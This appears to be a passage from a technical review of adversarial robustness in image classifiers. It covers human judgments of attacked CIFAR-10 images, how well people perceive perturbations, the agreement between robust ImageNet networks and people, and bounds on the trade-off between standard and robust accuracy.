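The argument that human vision proves a classifier can be both accurate and robust assumes that the attacks don't affect people. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this assumption on the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images for which AutoAttack fooled their best network. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 classified the altered images.

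They called an image valid if at least two of the four people classified it correctly or one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images, or 28 per cent, were invalid. Some no longer showed any clear object. For 39 per cent of the invalid images, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network, for instance because a horse had come to resemble another animal.

If people correctly classified every image that the network got right under attack, their average accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.5 per cent, close to the predicted plateau. Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7 to 79.5 per cent and human accuracy to 96.5 per cent. Invalid images therefore explain only part of the network's errors. The attacks targeted the network, so the human figure is not a robust accuracy in the usual sense. Attacks aimed at people might fool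 them more often.

The study used only three raters, all from the team that ran it, and CIFAR-10 images are tiny. In a larger survey, Redgrave and Czajka asked 330 people whether photographs of birds had been altered. At 8/255, more than 80 per cent of the answers were right, while at 1/255 people almost always missed the change. The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 is evidently visible on larger photographs, though people can notice alterations too small to mislead them.

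Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) asked whether robust networks draw their boundaries where people do in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They used an image generator to create 1,008 images on which two of four robust ImageNet networks strongly disagreed. For example, one network labelled an image a lion and the other labelled it a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each network matched 48.6 to 51.3 per cent of their choices on the images made so that it would disagree with another network.

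The average is near 50 per cent by design, because the two networks always give opposite answers and a person who disagrees with one must agree with the other. It is more informative that none of the four was clearly closer to people than the rest. A better test used 17 other robust networks that were not used to create the images. They agreed with people 67.3 per cent of the time, whereas people agreed with each other 81.3 per cent. Current robust networks do not classify as people do, although human vision may still be evidence that a better classifier is possible.

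### Which causes the measurements support

| Measurement | Cause it supports | What it fails to separate |
|---|---|---|
| Generated images raise both accuracies | Scarce data | Whether any loss would remain with unlimited data |
| Larger networks raise both accuracies | Limited function class, including superposition | A larger network may also be easier to train |
| Weak adversarial training helps transformers and harms convolutional networks | Function class or training method | Which of the two is responsible |
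| Networks learn from images with the wrong labels | Fragile features | Whether robust features carry the same information |
| Stronger training attacks exchange standard for robust accuracy | Any cause that forces a choice between the two | Population trade-off, function class and training method |
| People misread some attacked images | Overlap under attack, or attacks that change the true label | Whether the attacker could also move a photograph of another class to the same point |

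The standard benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, cannot test the effect of unequal class sizes, because each has classes of equal size. They also cannot directly test the results on boundary geometry, because that would require knowing how the label probabilities change near the Bayes boundary.

Measurements can put an upper bound on a population trade-off, but a measured gap between two networks does not show that one exists, since a better network might close it. On CIFAR-10, a transformer from Wu and colleagues reaches 95.8 per cent standard accuracy and about 75 per cent robust accuracy at 8/255, subject to sampling error and any attacks that AutoAttack missed. Reaching that level of robustness therefore need not lower standard accuracy by more than about 4.2 points, even compared with a classifier that never errs on unaltered images. For ImageNet at 4/255, the same bound at 71 per cent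 robust accuracy is 16.1 points, or 7.1 compared with the best ordinary network.

Robust accuracy at these levels may not require any loss of accuracy on unaltered photographs. Proving otherwise would require showing that every classifier with at least that much robust accuracy makes avoidable errors on such photographs, which training more networks cannot do.
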